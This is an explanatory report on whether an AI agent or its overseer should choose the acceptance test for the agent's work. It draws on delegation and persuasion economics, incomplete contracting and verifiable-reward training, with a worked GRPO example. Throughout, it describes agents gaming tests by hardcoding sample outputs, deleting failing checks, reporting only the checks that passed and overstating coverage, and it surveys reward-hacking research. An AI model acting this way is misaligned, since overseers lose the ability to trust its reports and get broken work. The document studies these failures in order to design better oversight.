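# Who should choose the acceptance test: the agent doing the work or its overseer

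## What an acceptance test is and who can choose it

An acceptance test is the procedure that determines whether someone accepts, pays for or rewards a piece of work. Engineers test machinery this way before delivery, customers test new computer systems before signing them off, and AI developers run huge numbers of these tests when training a model. The agent is the party doing the work, which in this report is usually an AI model and sometimes a human contractor. The overseer is the party that wants the work and accepts or rejects it, or a person or model acting for that party. Someone other than the overseer can write the test.

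Suppose a shop is moving to a new database, and its manager asks a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs) to write a program that imports 12,000 customer records. The old system has exported them as a plain table with one customer per row.

The manager could write the test before the agent starts. The test would run the program on a sample of 200 rows, then check that the database holds 200 customers whose names and email addresses match the sample. This is an overseer-fixed test. It takes ten minutes to write, and the manager never has to open the full export.

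The manager could instead let the agent choose the test. The agent reads the export and finds things the manager has forgotten, such as postcodes that begin with a zero, dates in two formats, and couples who share one email address. It writes the program, makes up five tidy rows, checks that all five arrive in the database, and reports that its tests pass. This is an agent-chosen test because the agent wrote it for its own work and nobody else approved it.

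A negotiated test is a middle course. Before writing any code, the agent proposes a list of success criteria, the conditions that the work must meet. Every row must either arrive in the database or appear in a list of rejects with a reason. Postcodes must keep their leading zeros, dates must come out in one format, and the program may reject no more than 2% of rows. The manager lowers the 2% limit to 0.5%, adds that two people who share an email address must remain separate customers, and approves the list before work starts.

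### Six decisions in one

Choosing the test involves several acts. Somebody drafts the criteria, and somebody approves them. At some point the criteria freeze, after which nobody may change them unless the overseer agrees. Somebody runs the test. Somebody also decides who may see it, which matters because an agent that knows the 200 sample rows can build its program around them. A held-out test checks the same requirements with material that the agent never sees. Somebody must also decide whether a pass is final, or whether the manager may still inspect the database and send the program back if they dislike what they find.

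| Decision | Overseer-fixed test | Agent-chosen test | Negotiated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts the criteria | Overseer | Agent | Agent |
| Who approves them | Overseer | Nobody but the agent | Overseer, often after amending them |
| When they freeze | Before work starts | Often never; the agent can revise them up to delivery | On approval, before work starts |
| Who runs the test | Usually the overseer or the overseer's software | Usually the agent | Either |
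| Who may see it | Overseer decides, and can hold part of it back | Agent sees all of it | Both see the criteria; the overseer can keep particular test cases secret |
| Whether a pass is final | Often, above all where payment or reward is automatic | Only if the overseer takes the agent's word | Usually, on the points that the criteria cover |

The regimes differ in who drafts, approves and freezes the test. Either the agent or the overseer can do the other steps under any regime. For example, a manager who writes the test may still let the agent run it.

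Even the drafting can be divided between the overseer and the agent. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Specialist Syllabus Foundation Level Acceptance Testing* (2019), from an international board that certifies software testers, separates acceptance criteria from acceptance tests. Criteria are true-or-false statements that define what to check, and tests define how to check it. The syllabus recommends that business analysts and testers, possibly with developers, start on both together while they are still gathering requirements. In the shop, the manager could write the criterion that postcodes survive the import and leave the agent to write the procedure that checks it.

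Developers who use coding agents divide decisions roughly this way. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, surveyed 171 of them in August and September 2026. Of those who answered, 83% gave the human all or most of the say over what a task must achieve to be acceptable, 73% over what counts as evidence that it works, and 86% over the final judgment that a change is ready to ship. But 66% put the agent wholly or mainly in charge of implementing the change and checking it with tests. Opinions were more mixed on working out a specification or plan, with 54% leaning to the human, 31% wanting an equal share and 15% leaning to the agent. The respondents came through the researchers' own networks and LinkedIn groups, and most worked in Germany, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, the same people gave very different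 answers about decisions that the phrase "choosing the test" covers.

### Unit tests, rewards, rubrics and judges

Software tests are usually made up of unit tests, short programs that each run one part of the code in isolation and compare the result with the expected one. For instance, a unit test might give the postcode routine "01234" and check that it returns "01234". According to ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), developers normally run unit tests themselves, whereas the intended users should ideally do the acceptance testing. But an overseer can use a set of unit tests as the acceptance test, and people who build and train coding agents often do.

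When a model is trained by reinforcement learning, the result of the test becomes a reward, a number that the training procedure tries to raise. The model produces answers, each answer earns a reward, and the procedure adjusts the model to make the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. The model that produces the answers is called the policy. When a program such as a test suite computes the reward, researchers call the method verifiable-reward training, or RLVR. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the policy optimises the reward the designer implemented, not the one the designer had in mind. Whoever writes the test used in training therefore influences what the model becomes good at.

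No short program can compute whether a market analysis is good, so for such work overseers use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for judging an answer. The judge is often a second language model, which reads the work and the rubric and returns a score or a verdict. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, documentation for developers building on its Claude models, describes one such setup, in which the user supplies the rubric and a grader scores each criterion separately without seeing the working model's conversation. The agent then revises its work, for up to three rounds by default. The documentation recommends criteria like "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" over "The data looks good", because vague criteria give inconsistent scores. It also suggests that a user without a rubric give Claude a good example and ask it to analyze the example and draft a rubric from that analysis.

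Coding tools now on the market cover all three regimes. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can set a completion condition with /goal. The agent runs the checks, and after each turn a second, smaller model reads the conversation and decides whether the condition holds. The second model doesn't run commands or open files, so it relies on what the working agent has put into the conversation. The user can replace the condition at any time. Without a goal, in automatic mode, Claude stops when it judges the work done, which amounts to an agent-chosen test. In May 2026 VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's tool also let the model decide when the work was done, though users could attach their own evaluator.

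Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow* is a negotiated arrangement. Kiro, a programming environment with a built-in agent, drafts acceptance criteria in a fixed sentence pattern ("WHEN… THE SYSTEM SHALL…"). The user amends and confirms them before Kiro produces a design. The freeze is soft, because the user can revise the criteria later and have Kiro update the design to match.

### What to check, and how much is enough

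The manager's 0.5% ceiling on rejected rows involves two choices, a measure and a level. The measure is the quantity tested, here the share of rows that the program rejects. The level is the threshold for passing, here 0.5%. Anthropic's sample rubric for a financial model requires revenue projections for "at least 5 years", so the measure is the number of years and the level is five.

Different parties may be better at each. The agent has read the export and can see that postcodes need checking. The manager knows what a lost customer costs the shop, and can work out that 2% of 12,000 is 240 people while 0.5% is 60.

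The two choices also go wrong in different ways. If the level is wrong, the overseer can change it, though a stricter ceiling rejects more good work as well as more bad work. But changing the level can't fix a wrong measure. Even if the manager lowered the ceiling on rejected rows to zero, the program could still strip the leading zero from every postcode, because a row that arrives with a damaged postcode doesn't count as rejected.

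### False acceptance, false rejection and gaming

False acceptance means bad work passes. The manager's original 200-row test compared only names and email addresses, so the program that damages postcodes passes it and the shop's parcels go astray. False rejection means good work fails. Suppose a clerk entered one customer in the sample twice. A careful program merges the two rows, as the shop would want, but it then fails the test because the database has 199 customers and the test requires 200.

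False acceptance can easily happen in ordinary software projects because their tests often don't run the changed code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined changes that coding agents had submitted to existing projects and found that the projects' own tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. For 64.8% of the Python submissions, the existing tests ran none of the changed lines, so a pass could show at most that the old code still worked.

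Gaming means raising the test result without delivering what the overseer wanted. For example, the agent's program might check whether its input is the manager's sample file and, if so, write the 200 expected records straight into the database. The program would be useless on the real export. Gaming is usually called reward hacking when the test supplies a training reward. Another term in the literature is specification gaming, which *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves for the behaviour of models in use and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats as a synonym of reward hacking.

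*AI Finds A Way* sorts the cases by what the designer has to repair. Sometimes the scoring rule is at fault. If the test only counted customers, a program could reach 200 by adding blank records, and the designer would need a better criterion. In other cases the rule is reasonable but the surroundings let the agent get around it. For example, an agent with permission to edit the test file might delete the check that fails, so the manager needs to lock the file. The boundary between the two kinds of case is fuzzy because the rule and the surroundings together make up the task.

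A bad program can pass the test without the agent having gamed it. The agent may have written a date routine meant to handle both formats but made a mistake with the last day of February, which is an honest failure. Or the manager may have asked for "customers" and the agent included everyone who had ever requested a quote. That is an honest misunderstanding, because the program correctly does what the agent thought the manager wanted. A more thorough test would catch the date error, but the misunderstanding calls for a clearer request.

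Scores alone often cannot distinguish gaming from honest failure. *SpecBench* (2026) has coding agents build large systems with one set of tests visible, scores the results again on held-out tests, and uses the difference to measure reward hacking. The hacking it describes comes from building features in isolation from one another, not from tampering with tests, so it could as easily be called honest failure at a hard design problem. A gap between the two scores is therefore good evidence of false acceptance but much weaker evidence of gaming.

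*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) defines hacking by the act instead. Any edit to the test files counts as hacking, even if the program turns out to be correct, but reading them does not. That rule is easy to apply, but it means some good work counts as hacking. A rougher guide is whether a step would have any purpose if there were no test. Code that recognises the sample file would have no purpose, but a faulty date routine was at least an attempt to read dates.

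Misunderstandings are especially troublesome when the same party does the work and writes the test. ISTQB warns that vague requirements lead testers to make assumptions about what the customer expects, which results in flawed tests. An agent that has misread "customers" will build the same mistake into its program and its test, so the program will pass. The manager's own test, though crude, might expose the surplus people.

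### Tests that agents write as tools

Most of the tests that a coding agent writes don't determine whether its work is accepted. For example, the agent might write a scratch file, run an import on three rows, look at the output and fix a bug. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied the tests that six models wrote while working on 500 real software problems. A benchmark's own tests determined whether a solution counted. The researchers compared assertions, which fail if a condition does not hold, with print statements, which show the agent a value but cannot by themselves make a test fail. Prints outnumbered assertions in all five models that wrote enough tests to compare. On problems that it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 prints and 5 assertions.

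Writing tests more often was not associated with solving more problems either. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the problems and created new test files on 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and created them on 97.6%. When Chen and colleagues told two models to write new test files and two others not to, the number of problems solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and no difference was statistically significant. These models are from 2025, and each ran only once per problem under each instruction, so the study could have missed small effects.

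A working test becomes an acceptance test when someone accepts the work because it passed. A manager who pays after reading that all tests pass has turned those tests into acceptance tests without writing or approving any of them.

### The agent's knowledge and the agent's interest

The agent often knows more about the task than the overseer does. In the shop, only the agent had read the export. ISTQB says that human developers can efficiently find many defects in their own code because they know it well, but that an independent tester, who has different biases, is likely to notice different defects.

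The agent also gains from an easy test. A contractor collects the fee sooner, and a model in training earns more reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned that reward, whether or not the model has anything like a motive. Agents can drift toward easy tests even when no payment depends on the result. *SCATE* (2026) reports that coding agents favour simple methods and straight-line paths through a program even when explicitly told to test as much of the code as possible. In its example, Google's Gemini CLI reported that its tests were "generated and verified" although they had exercised 31% of the branches in the code, the points where a program can go one way or another.

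An overseer who writes the whole test forgoes what the agent knows, but the agent benefits from an easy test, so leaving it all to the agent is risky too. The overseer has to choose which of the six decisions to delegate, and for what kinds of work the benefit of the agent's knowledge outweighs the harm from its interest in an easy test. Economists have modeled this trade-off formally.

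## What economic theory says about letting the agent choose

Since the 1970s, economists have asked how much freedom a principal (here, the overseer) should give an agent who knows more but wants something slightly different. Bengt Holmström introduced the basic model in 1977, as Ball and Gao (2023) recount in *Benefiting from Bias*. In this model, the agent picks a number and the principal may restrict the choices. For an acceptance test, that number can be the test's strictness.

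### A floor under the agent's choice

We can measure strictness on a scale from 0 to 1. In the database import, 0 might mean that the program may reject 2% of the rows, and 1 that it may reject none. The right strictness, θ, depends on the state of the export. If many records are so garbled that nobody could use them, the shop is better off without them and θ is low. If the export is clean, there is no good reason to reject any rows and θ is close to 1. The agent has read the export and knows θ. The manager knows only that θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

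The manager wants a test of strictness θ, while the agent wants an easier one, of strictness θ − b, where b is the agent's bias. Each party's loss is the square of the distance between the actual strictness and the strictness that party wants, so a miss of 0.2 produces four times the loss of a miss of 0.1. The manager cannot pay more for a stricter test and can only decide which levels of strictness to allow.

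If the manager fixes the test in advance, the best guess is 1/2, and the expected loss is the average of (θ − 1/2)², which is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the agent chooses freely, it picks θ − b and the manager's loss is b². Free choice is therefore better for the manager when b² is less than 1/12, which means b is below about 0.29. Even a test that is always too easy by a quarter of the 0-to-1 scale serves the manager better than one fixed without looking at the data. The manager can't remove the bias by adding b to the agent's proposal, because an agent that expects the correction will propose something lower.

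The manager can do better than either by setting a floor, f, and letting the agent choose anything at or above it. The agent gets its favourite, θ − b, whenever θ is greater than f + b. Otherwise it settles for f. The manager's expected loss has one term for each case:

L(f) = ∫₀^(f+b) (θ − f)² dθ + (1 − f − b)b² = (f³ + b³)/3 + (1 − f − b)b²

The slope of this expression is f² − b², which is negative when f is below b and positive when f is above it. The loss is therefore smallest at f = b, where it equals b² − 4b³/3.

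| Agent's bias | Fixed test | Free choice | Free choice above a floor at b |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| b = 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

With b = 0.2, the agent chooses the floor whenever θ is below 0.4. The average θ is then 0.2, so the floor is what the manager would choose if they knew only that the agent had hit it. Ball and Gao give the same condition for the opposite case, in which the agent wants high numbers and the principal sets a cap. The floor never leaves the manager worse off than free choice, because the agent's number always misses θ by b under free choice and by at most b at the floor.

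With b = 0.4, the agent chooses the floor in 80% of cases. Its knowledge affects the test only in the fifth of cases that call for the strictest tests, so the manager gains only about a tenth over the fixed test. At b = 0.5, the floor reaches 1/2 and the agent always chooses it, so the result is the same as with the fixed test.

Holmström proved that a continuous range of permitted choices is optimal when θ is evenly spread, losses are squared and the bias is constant. *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991) lets the bias vary with θ. According to Ball and Gao's summary of the result, a range remains best unless the bias is very sensitive to θ, in which case the principal should offer just two options. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives conditions under which a range is optimal in a more general setting, and shows that they hold when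 the two parties' preferences are close enough. So the simple rule "anything above this floor" has good support for agents with modest biases, but less for an agent whose preference for easy tests grows quickly with the difficulty of the job.

### When the overseer does not know the bias

The manager has to know b to set the floor. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) objects that classic delegation models assume this knowledge, which is unrealistic for AI systems. The formula for L(f) gives the expected loss when the manager misjudges b. If the manager believes b is 0.2 and sets the floor there, but the true bias is 0.4, the expected loss is 0.088, slightly worse than ignoring the agent and fixing the test at 1/2. If the manager instead sets the floor at 0.4 and the true bias is 0.2, the expected loss is 0.040, less than half that of the fixed test. A manager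 who is unsure of b should therefore set the floor on the high side.

No value of b describes an agent that wants to do harm. *Friend or Foe* (2025) studies an AI that may want either to help its designer or to hurt them. The designer cannot tell which, so they limit the possible damage by restricting the AI's information and discretion. The paper contrasts this approach with earlier research on an overseer who can run many tests on an AI with imperfect recall. In that research, misaligned AIs either eventually slip up or behave well to avoid detection.

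The manager may also have no idea how likely each value of θ is. In *Delegation without Priors* (2026), the principal is in this position but knows how the agent's bias depends on θ. The best rule always allows the agent a set of default actions and randomizes how much more freedom it gets. For the import, the manager might always allow limits between 0% and 0.5%, and decide at random whether to allow looser ones.

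### An agent that has to look first

The basic model assumes the agent already has the relevant knowledge, but acquiring it can take work, such as reading 12,000 rows. Ball and Gao study an agent who starts out knowing no more than the principal and can investigate with effort. If the agent's bias is small, the best set of options for the principal to allow leaves out those close to what the agent would choose without investigating.

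With b = 0.2, an agent that has not read the export would aim for a strictness of 0.3, the average θ less its bias, which corresponds to a limit of 1.4% on rejected rows. The manager could forbid limits close to 1.4%. An agent that has not read the export must then pick a limit it expects to dislike, while an agent that has read it will often want a limit outside that range anyway. The rule sometimes blocks the right limit, and the manager accepts that loss to get the agent to read the export. Under some conditions the manager even prefers an agent with a small bias to one with none, because the bias lets the manager punish ignorance with less loss.

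All this assumes an agent that weighs the effort of investigating against the harm of a bad choice. A model might do this if its training penalised long runs. Otherwise the manager may get better results by telling it to read the file.

In *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives*, Ambrus and Egorov (2009) consider a principal who can't use money freely but can attach tedious paperwork to certain choices. For example, a manager might allow a 2% limit only with a written justification for every kind of rejected row. Having to write the justifications would deter a human contractor from choosing that limit. A language model can produce ten pages of them with little effort, so with an AI agent the requirement would be useful only if the justifications informed the manager.

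### Choosing a test to persuade

In the delegation model, tests differ only in how strict they are. But an agent can also design a test to produce results that lead the overseer to accept the work. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much this kind of design can influence a rational audience. In its example, a prosecutor chooses what to investigate, and the judge knows that the prosecutor always wants a conviction. The numbers in the example also apply to an agent and an overseer.

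Suppose a piece of work is good with probability 0.3. The overseer sees the test result and accepts the work if they think it is at least 50% likely to be good. Without a test, they would reject everything. A perfect test would pass 30% of the work. But the agent chooses the test, and it wants as much work accepted as possible.

The agent's best test passes all the good work, because failing any would lose an acceptance. It also passes as much bad work as it can while the overseer still accepts whatever passes, which works out to 3/7 of the bad work. Good work contributes 0.3 to the pass rate, and bad work contributes 0.7 × 3/7, which is also 0.3. So 60% of all work passes, and half of what passes is bad. The overseer knows this and still accepts work that passes, because it is exactly 50% likely to be good, which is just enough to justify accepting it.

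An overseer who follows the test is right about the 30% of work that is good and the 40% that is bad and fails, a total of 70%. They would also be right 70% of the time if they rejected everything without looking. The test does carry information, since a fail proves that the work is bad, but the agent has chosen the test so that the overseer gains nothing by acting on the result.

Suppose the overseer commits to accept only work that is at least 90% likely to be good. The agent still passes all the good work, but bad work can make up only a tenth of the passes. Since 30% of the work is good, the pass rate is 0.3/0.9, or one third.

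| Overseer's bar | Work that passes | Share of passing work that is bad | Overseer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| 90% | 33% | 10% | 97% |
| 100% | 30% | 0% | 100% |

The agent accepts this because a third is better than nothing. But the overseer must be able to stick to the 90% bar. Suppose the agent ignores the announcement and brings a test for which 60% of the work that passes is good. Accepting work that passes is then more likely to be right than rejecting it, so the overseer is tempted to give in. An agent that foresees this has no reason to meet the bar. A rule built into software, or one that a colleague has to sign off, is harder to abandon than a resolution.

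The overseer gains by setting a higher bar than they need. If a false acceptance is as bad as a false rejection, they need work to be at least 50% likely to be good before accepting it. If a false acceptance were nine times as bad, they would need 90% and could hold to that bar without commitment, but they would do no better than by rejecting everything. One in 30 of all pieces would be bad but accepted, and at a loss of 9 each, that averages 0.3 per piece. Rejecting everything would lose the 30% of pieces that are good, at a loss of 1 each, which also averages 0.3.

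Part of the agent's power in the original game comes from moving first. *Information Bargaining* (2025) checked five language models against 62 settings with known theoretical answers, then tested this idea by having language models play persuasion games. The results from the two models that passed the check, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, supported the view that the sender's advantage comes partly from proposing first. If the overseer announces a bar before the agent designs the test, the agent no longer moves first. Three of the five models failed the check, so an AI agent may not play as the theory predicts, although all five models are now old.

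Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the overseer sees which test the agent chose, that the agent cannot falsify the result, and that the agent starts with no private knowledge of whether the work is good. They argue that such conditions are common enough. Medical journals, for instance, require researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone, which fixes the test much as an overseer's approval does. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), on persuasion by language models, counters that the need to commit beforehand limits the theory's use in open-ended conversation.

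A coding agent often breaks these conditions. It usually knows which parts of its program it rushed, and a manager who reads "all tests pass" may never open the test file. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that an agent that cannot commit can do no better against a rational audience than in their model, so 60% is a ceiling. That ceiling protects an overseer only if they discount a pass properly, and an overseer who takes every pass at face value can end up accepting everything.

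### Minimum standards for tests that sellers choose

DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, drop the assumption that the audience always sees the test. A seller privately chooses a test for an item of unknown quality. The test may produce no usable result. If it produces one, the seller can reveal or hide it, and buyers learn which test the seller chose only if they see a result. When the seller reveals nothing, buyers can't tell whether the item failed or the test produced no usable result. Buyers pay what they expect the item to be worth.

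DeMarzo and colleagues prove that the seller chooses the test for which buyers offer the least when no result is reported. Suppose buyers expect every seller to take test A, but would offer a silent seller less if they knew the seller had taken test B. A seller can then secretly take B and reveal the result if it is good. If it is bad, the seller stays silent and gets the higher price buyers offer silent sellers they think took A. Because switching to B is profitable, sellers won't settle on A, and the only test they will settle on is the one with the lowest price for silence.

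If the seller chooses the test, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate, and the pass mark will be too low. A seller gains by revealing that a product is worth more than what an untested one sells for, so the pass mark falls to that price. Products that barely pass then sell for the same price as the best, even though they are worth about as much as untested ones.

Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and one test in five produces no result. The sellers' pass mark then settles at 0.31. Prices are closest to true quality when the mark is 0.57, halfway between the average quality of the products that pass and that of the rest. Raising the mark to that level cuts the average squared error in prices by about a quarter, from 0.054 to 0.041.

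A regulator can get this result by banning any mark below 0.57, because sellers will then choose exactly 0.57. If tests cost money, raising the minimum slightly also reduces spending on testing, because fewer sellers find a test worth taking. This minimum closely resembles the floor in the delegation model, which restrained an informed agent's bias, but the reason for it is different. Sellers start out knowing no more than buyers and, when testing is free, gain nothing on average from their choice of test, yet they still choose tests that are too easy.

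Letting the agent choose distorts the pass mark but not the quality of the measurement. Sellers prefer tests that are more accurate and more likely to yield a result. So an overseer might reasonably set the pass mark and let the agent choose how to measure the work.

DeMarzo and colleagues also consider sellers who know something about their product beforehand. Sellers with good news choose harder tests to set themselves apart from those with bad news, who take the easy one. An overseer can therefore learn something from an agent's choice before any test has run. *Designing the Optimal Menu of Tests* builds on this idea with a decision-maker who offers several tests, requires the agent to pick one, and treats the pick as evidence. Under some conditions the menu should include a test that is less informative than another on offer, because the agent's willingness to take the more informative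 one is then evidence about the agent.

A familiar problem with coding agents is that they can run five checks and report only the two that passed. Buyers in the model correctly take silence as a bad sign and lower their price. But a manager who doesn't know about the other three checks won't rate the work lower, so the agent has even less reason to choose a demanding test.

### Paying for an honest target

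So far, the overseer could not reward the agent for accepting a harder test. *The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) analyses a scheme that does. Under the older Soviet system, planners set a factory's target and paid a bonus for meeting it, so managers understated what their factories could produce. A reform that began in 1971 let the factory choose its own target and made the bonus depend on that choice.

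Planners first propose a tentative target T₀ with a tentative bonus B₀. They also publish three rates, α, β and γ, with 0 < α < β < γ. The factory then announces its own target T, and after producing output y it receives:

- B₀ + β(T − T₀) + α(y − T) if it meets or beats the target
- B₀ + β(T − T₀) − γ(T − y) if it falls short

Each unit promised and delivered earns β. Each unit beyond the promise earns only α, and each unit short of it costs γ. Suppose α is 0.2, β is 0.4, γ is 0.6, T₀ and B₀ are zero, and the factory knows it will produce 100 units.

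| Target announced | Paid for the promise | Adjustment | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 32 | +4 for 20 extra units | 36 |
| 100 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 120 | 48 | −12 for 20 missing units | 36 |

A factory that knows what it will produce earns the most by announcing that amount. A factory that is unsure gains β − α from raising the target by one unit if it reaches the target, and loses γ − β if it doesn't. It therefore raises the target until the chance of meeting it has fallen to (γ − β)/(γ − α). With these rates that is 50%, so the factory announces its median forecast. If the planners raised γ to 1.0, the factory would choose a target that it had a 75% chance of meeting. A factory that dislikes risk announces an even lower target.

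Weitzman also says how to set the rates. β should reflect the value of a unit that others can count on, α the value of one that arrives unexpectedly, and γ the damage done by an unexpected shortage. The shop's manager might care about all three. If the agent promises that 11,900 of the 12,000 customers will arrive intact, the manager can book a clerk for the other hundred. A shortfall of 500 discovered at the last minute would be much worse than one the agent had warned about early. Weitzman suggested the same approach for American government projects where the contractor knows the likely costs better than the government does. Some procurement rules go further and let suppliers propose the standards.

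If planners use this year's output to set next year's terms, a factory that does well under the scheme then faces harder terms. Weitzman modelled this problem separately in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). The reform eased the problem by fixing the rates for five years, but didn't remove it. In 1976 Weitzman was still waiting to see how the scheme would work in practice.

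An AI agent that does one job and stops has no bonus to lose, so the formula is directly useful mainly in training, where it could supply the reward. A model could predict how many hidden checks its program will pass, and it would earn the most reward by giving an accurate number.

Even then, the agent sets only the level, and the formula doesn't help the overseer choose the measure. Weitzman assumes that the factory's inputs and mix of products stay fixed, so the factory cannot reach its target by making more of whatever is easiest to make. A coding agent has no such restriction and could collect the full bonus for 11,900 rows that arrive with damaged postcodes. The scheme would give even less protection if the agent wrote its own tests, because it would then choose the measure too.

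### Why no test covers every case

The manager could add a criterion about postcodes, and then another about dates. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why the list would never be complete. Economists have long known that people can hardly ever write a complete contract, one that settles what happens in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the reward functions used to train AI are incomplete for mostly the same reasons.

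People drafting a contract can't anticipate everything, and trying to anticipate more takes time and money. Courts can't verify some of the things that matter, just as no known training method can teach some of the goals that matter. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

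A party may also keep quiet about a gap for its own advantage. If the agent has noticed the postcodes and the manager hasn't, mentioning them can only make the test harder to pass. In 2018 Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought that such bargaining applied less obviously to AI, since nobody pictured a machine negotiating its reward with its designer. Coding agents now draft acceptance criteria for a user's approval, which is closer to that kind of bargaining.

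Adding every measurable criterion to the test may also make the work worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who in 1991 studied agents with several tasks, only some of them measurable. Strong rewards for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the rest. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores, for example, will spend less time on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. Similarly, an AI agent given a strict test of half the requirements may do worse work overall than one given a more lenient test. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the same theory to AI alignment, where it describes the structure of the performance measure as unusually transparent.

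If the test doesn't cover a case, somebody must have the authority to decide it. In economic theory, this authority should go to the party whose decisions, where no contract specifies them, matter more to the joint result. In the extreme case, the owner sells the business to the agent, who then bears every consequence and has no reason to cut corners. The equivalent for an AI would be to make everything the overseer cares about its goal. That would make the acceptance test unnecessary, but nobody knows how to do it.

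Keeping the final say also has a drawback. In a model by Aghion and Tirole that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe, an agent puts less effort into learning about the job if a well-informed principal may overrule it. A manager who reserves the right to reject work that has passed the test guards against gaps in the test, but the agent may investigate less as a result.

Between people, law and custom supply much of what a contract leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays for each box carried across a room and doesn't mention vases. When a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it, knowing that the employer could charge for the damage, that others would hear about it, and that breaking the vase would feel wrong. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over.

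"Avoid vases" would not be an adequate rule either. If the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, most people would say to break the vase, unless perhaps it is sacred to the patients. The worker can predict what other people would condemn. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI needs this ability too, and must count expected condemnation against an action.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's work as mostly a conceptual framework, and the vase example does identify the problem without giving a method for solving it. The example also only partly fits language models. The box-moving robot had no information except its reward. A language model was trained on countless complaints about broken vases and mangled addresses, and if the manager asks whether a customer would mind losing the zero from a postcode, it will very probably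 answer yes. But how much that information affects its work depends largely on what its training rewarded. A contractor who ruins the postcodes may lose the next job, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that such outside penalties can transfer to machines.

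## Overseer-written tests as rewards in training

In verifiable-reward training, the overseer fixes a test before training starts. The model then attempts it repeatedly and changes slightly after each round of attempts. A contractor who finds a gap in an acceptance test can exploit it on one job, but a model that finds one during training is likely to make a habit of exploiting it, because each success makes the same behaviour more likely.

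### One training step, with numbers

Suppose one of the training problems is to write a routine that copies postcodes from an old table into a new database. The test feeds the routine "01234" and checks that the database then holds "01234". The model writes eight routines. Two treat the postcode as text and keep the leading zero, so the checker gives each a reward of 1. The other six treat it as a number and strip the zero, so each gets 0.

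The training procedure must now turn these rewards into changes to the model. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It compares each answer with the rest of its group by calculating an advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here Rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. With two successes in eight, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.433.

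| Routine | Number written | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the zero | 2 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Strips the zero | 6 | 0 | −0.58 |

To see what the update does, imagine a tiny model that makes only one choice, text or number, and chooses text 25% of the time. It stores a score for each option, and the gap between the two scores determines the probabilities. Raising the text score by a small amount raises the log-probability of a text answer by 0.75 times that amount and lowers that of a number answer by 0.25 times. GRPO weights these effects by the advantages and averages them over the group:

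(2 × 1.73 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.58 × 0.25) / 8 = 0.433

The same sum for the number score gives −0.433. With a step size of 0.5, the gap between the scores widens by 0.433, and the chance of choosing text rises from 25% to 34%. The same principle applies to a real model, but the change is much smaller and spread over billions of parameters, and GRPO limits how far one update can go.

If all eight routines had passed, or all eight had failed, every reward would have equalled the average and every advantage would have been zero. The model therefore learns from a test only while some of its attempts pass and others fail, so a test that was useful in the first week of training may be useless in the third.

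This kind of training is cheap because nobody has to read the answers. Earlier methods required paying people to compare answers and then training a second model to predict their preferences. A checker is a program that costs almost nothing to run and returns the same result every time. GRPO also avoids training another model to estimate how well the policy should be doing, because it uses the group average instead.

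The method works for mathematics and code, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run tests, but not for medical advice, explanations of a research area or creative writing. Even where people want long answers, developers have often trained models on short ones that a program can check. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) note in *DR Tulu* that most open "deep research" agents, which search the web and write reports, had trained on short factual questions.

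### What happens when a test is incomplete

Suppose one of the eight routines ignores its input and always writes "01234". The checker gives it a reward of 1, the same as the two good routines, and the update makes all three more likely. Held-out tests with other postcodes could catch the fake routine, but only if their results affect the reward or somebody looks at them.

The problem is older than language models. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets, and never finished the race.

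Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. Let J_test(π) be the average test reward that a policy π earns, and J_true(π) the average value of its work to the overseer. The test is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_test(π′) > J_test(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

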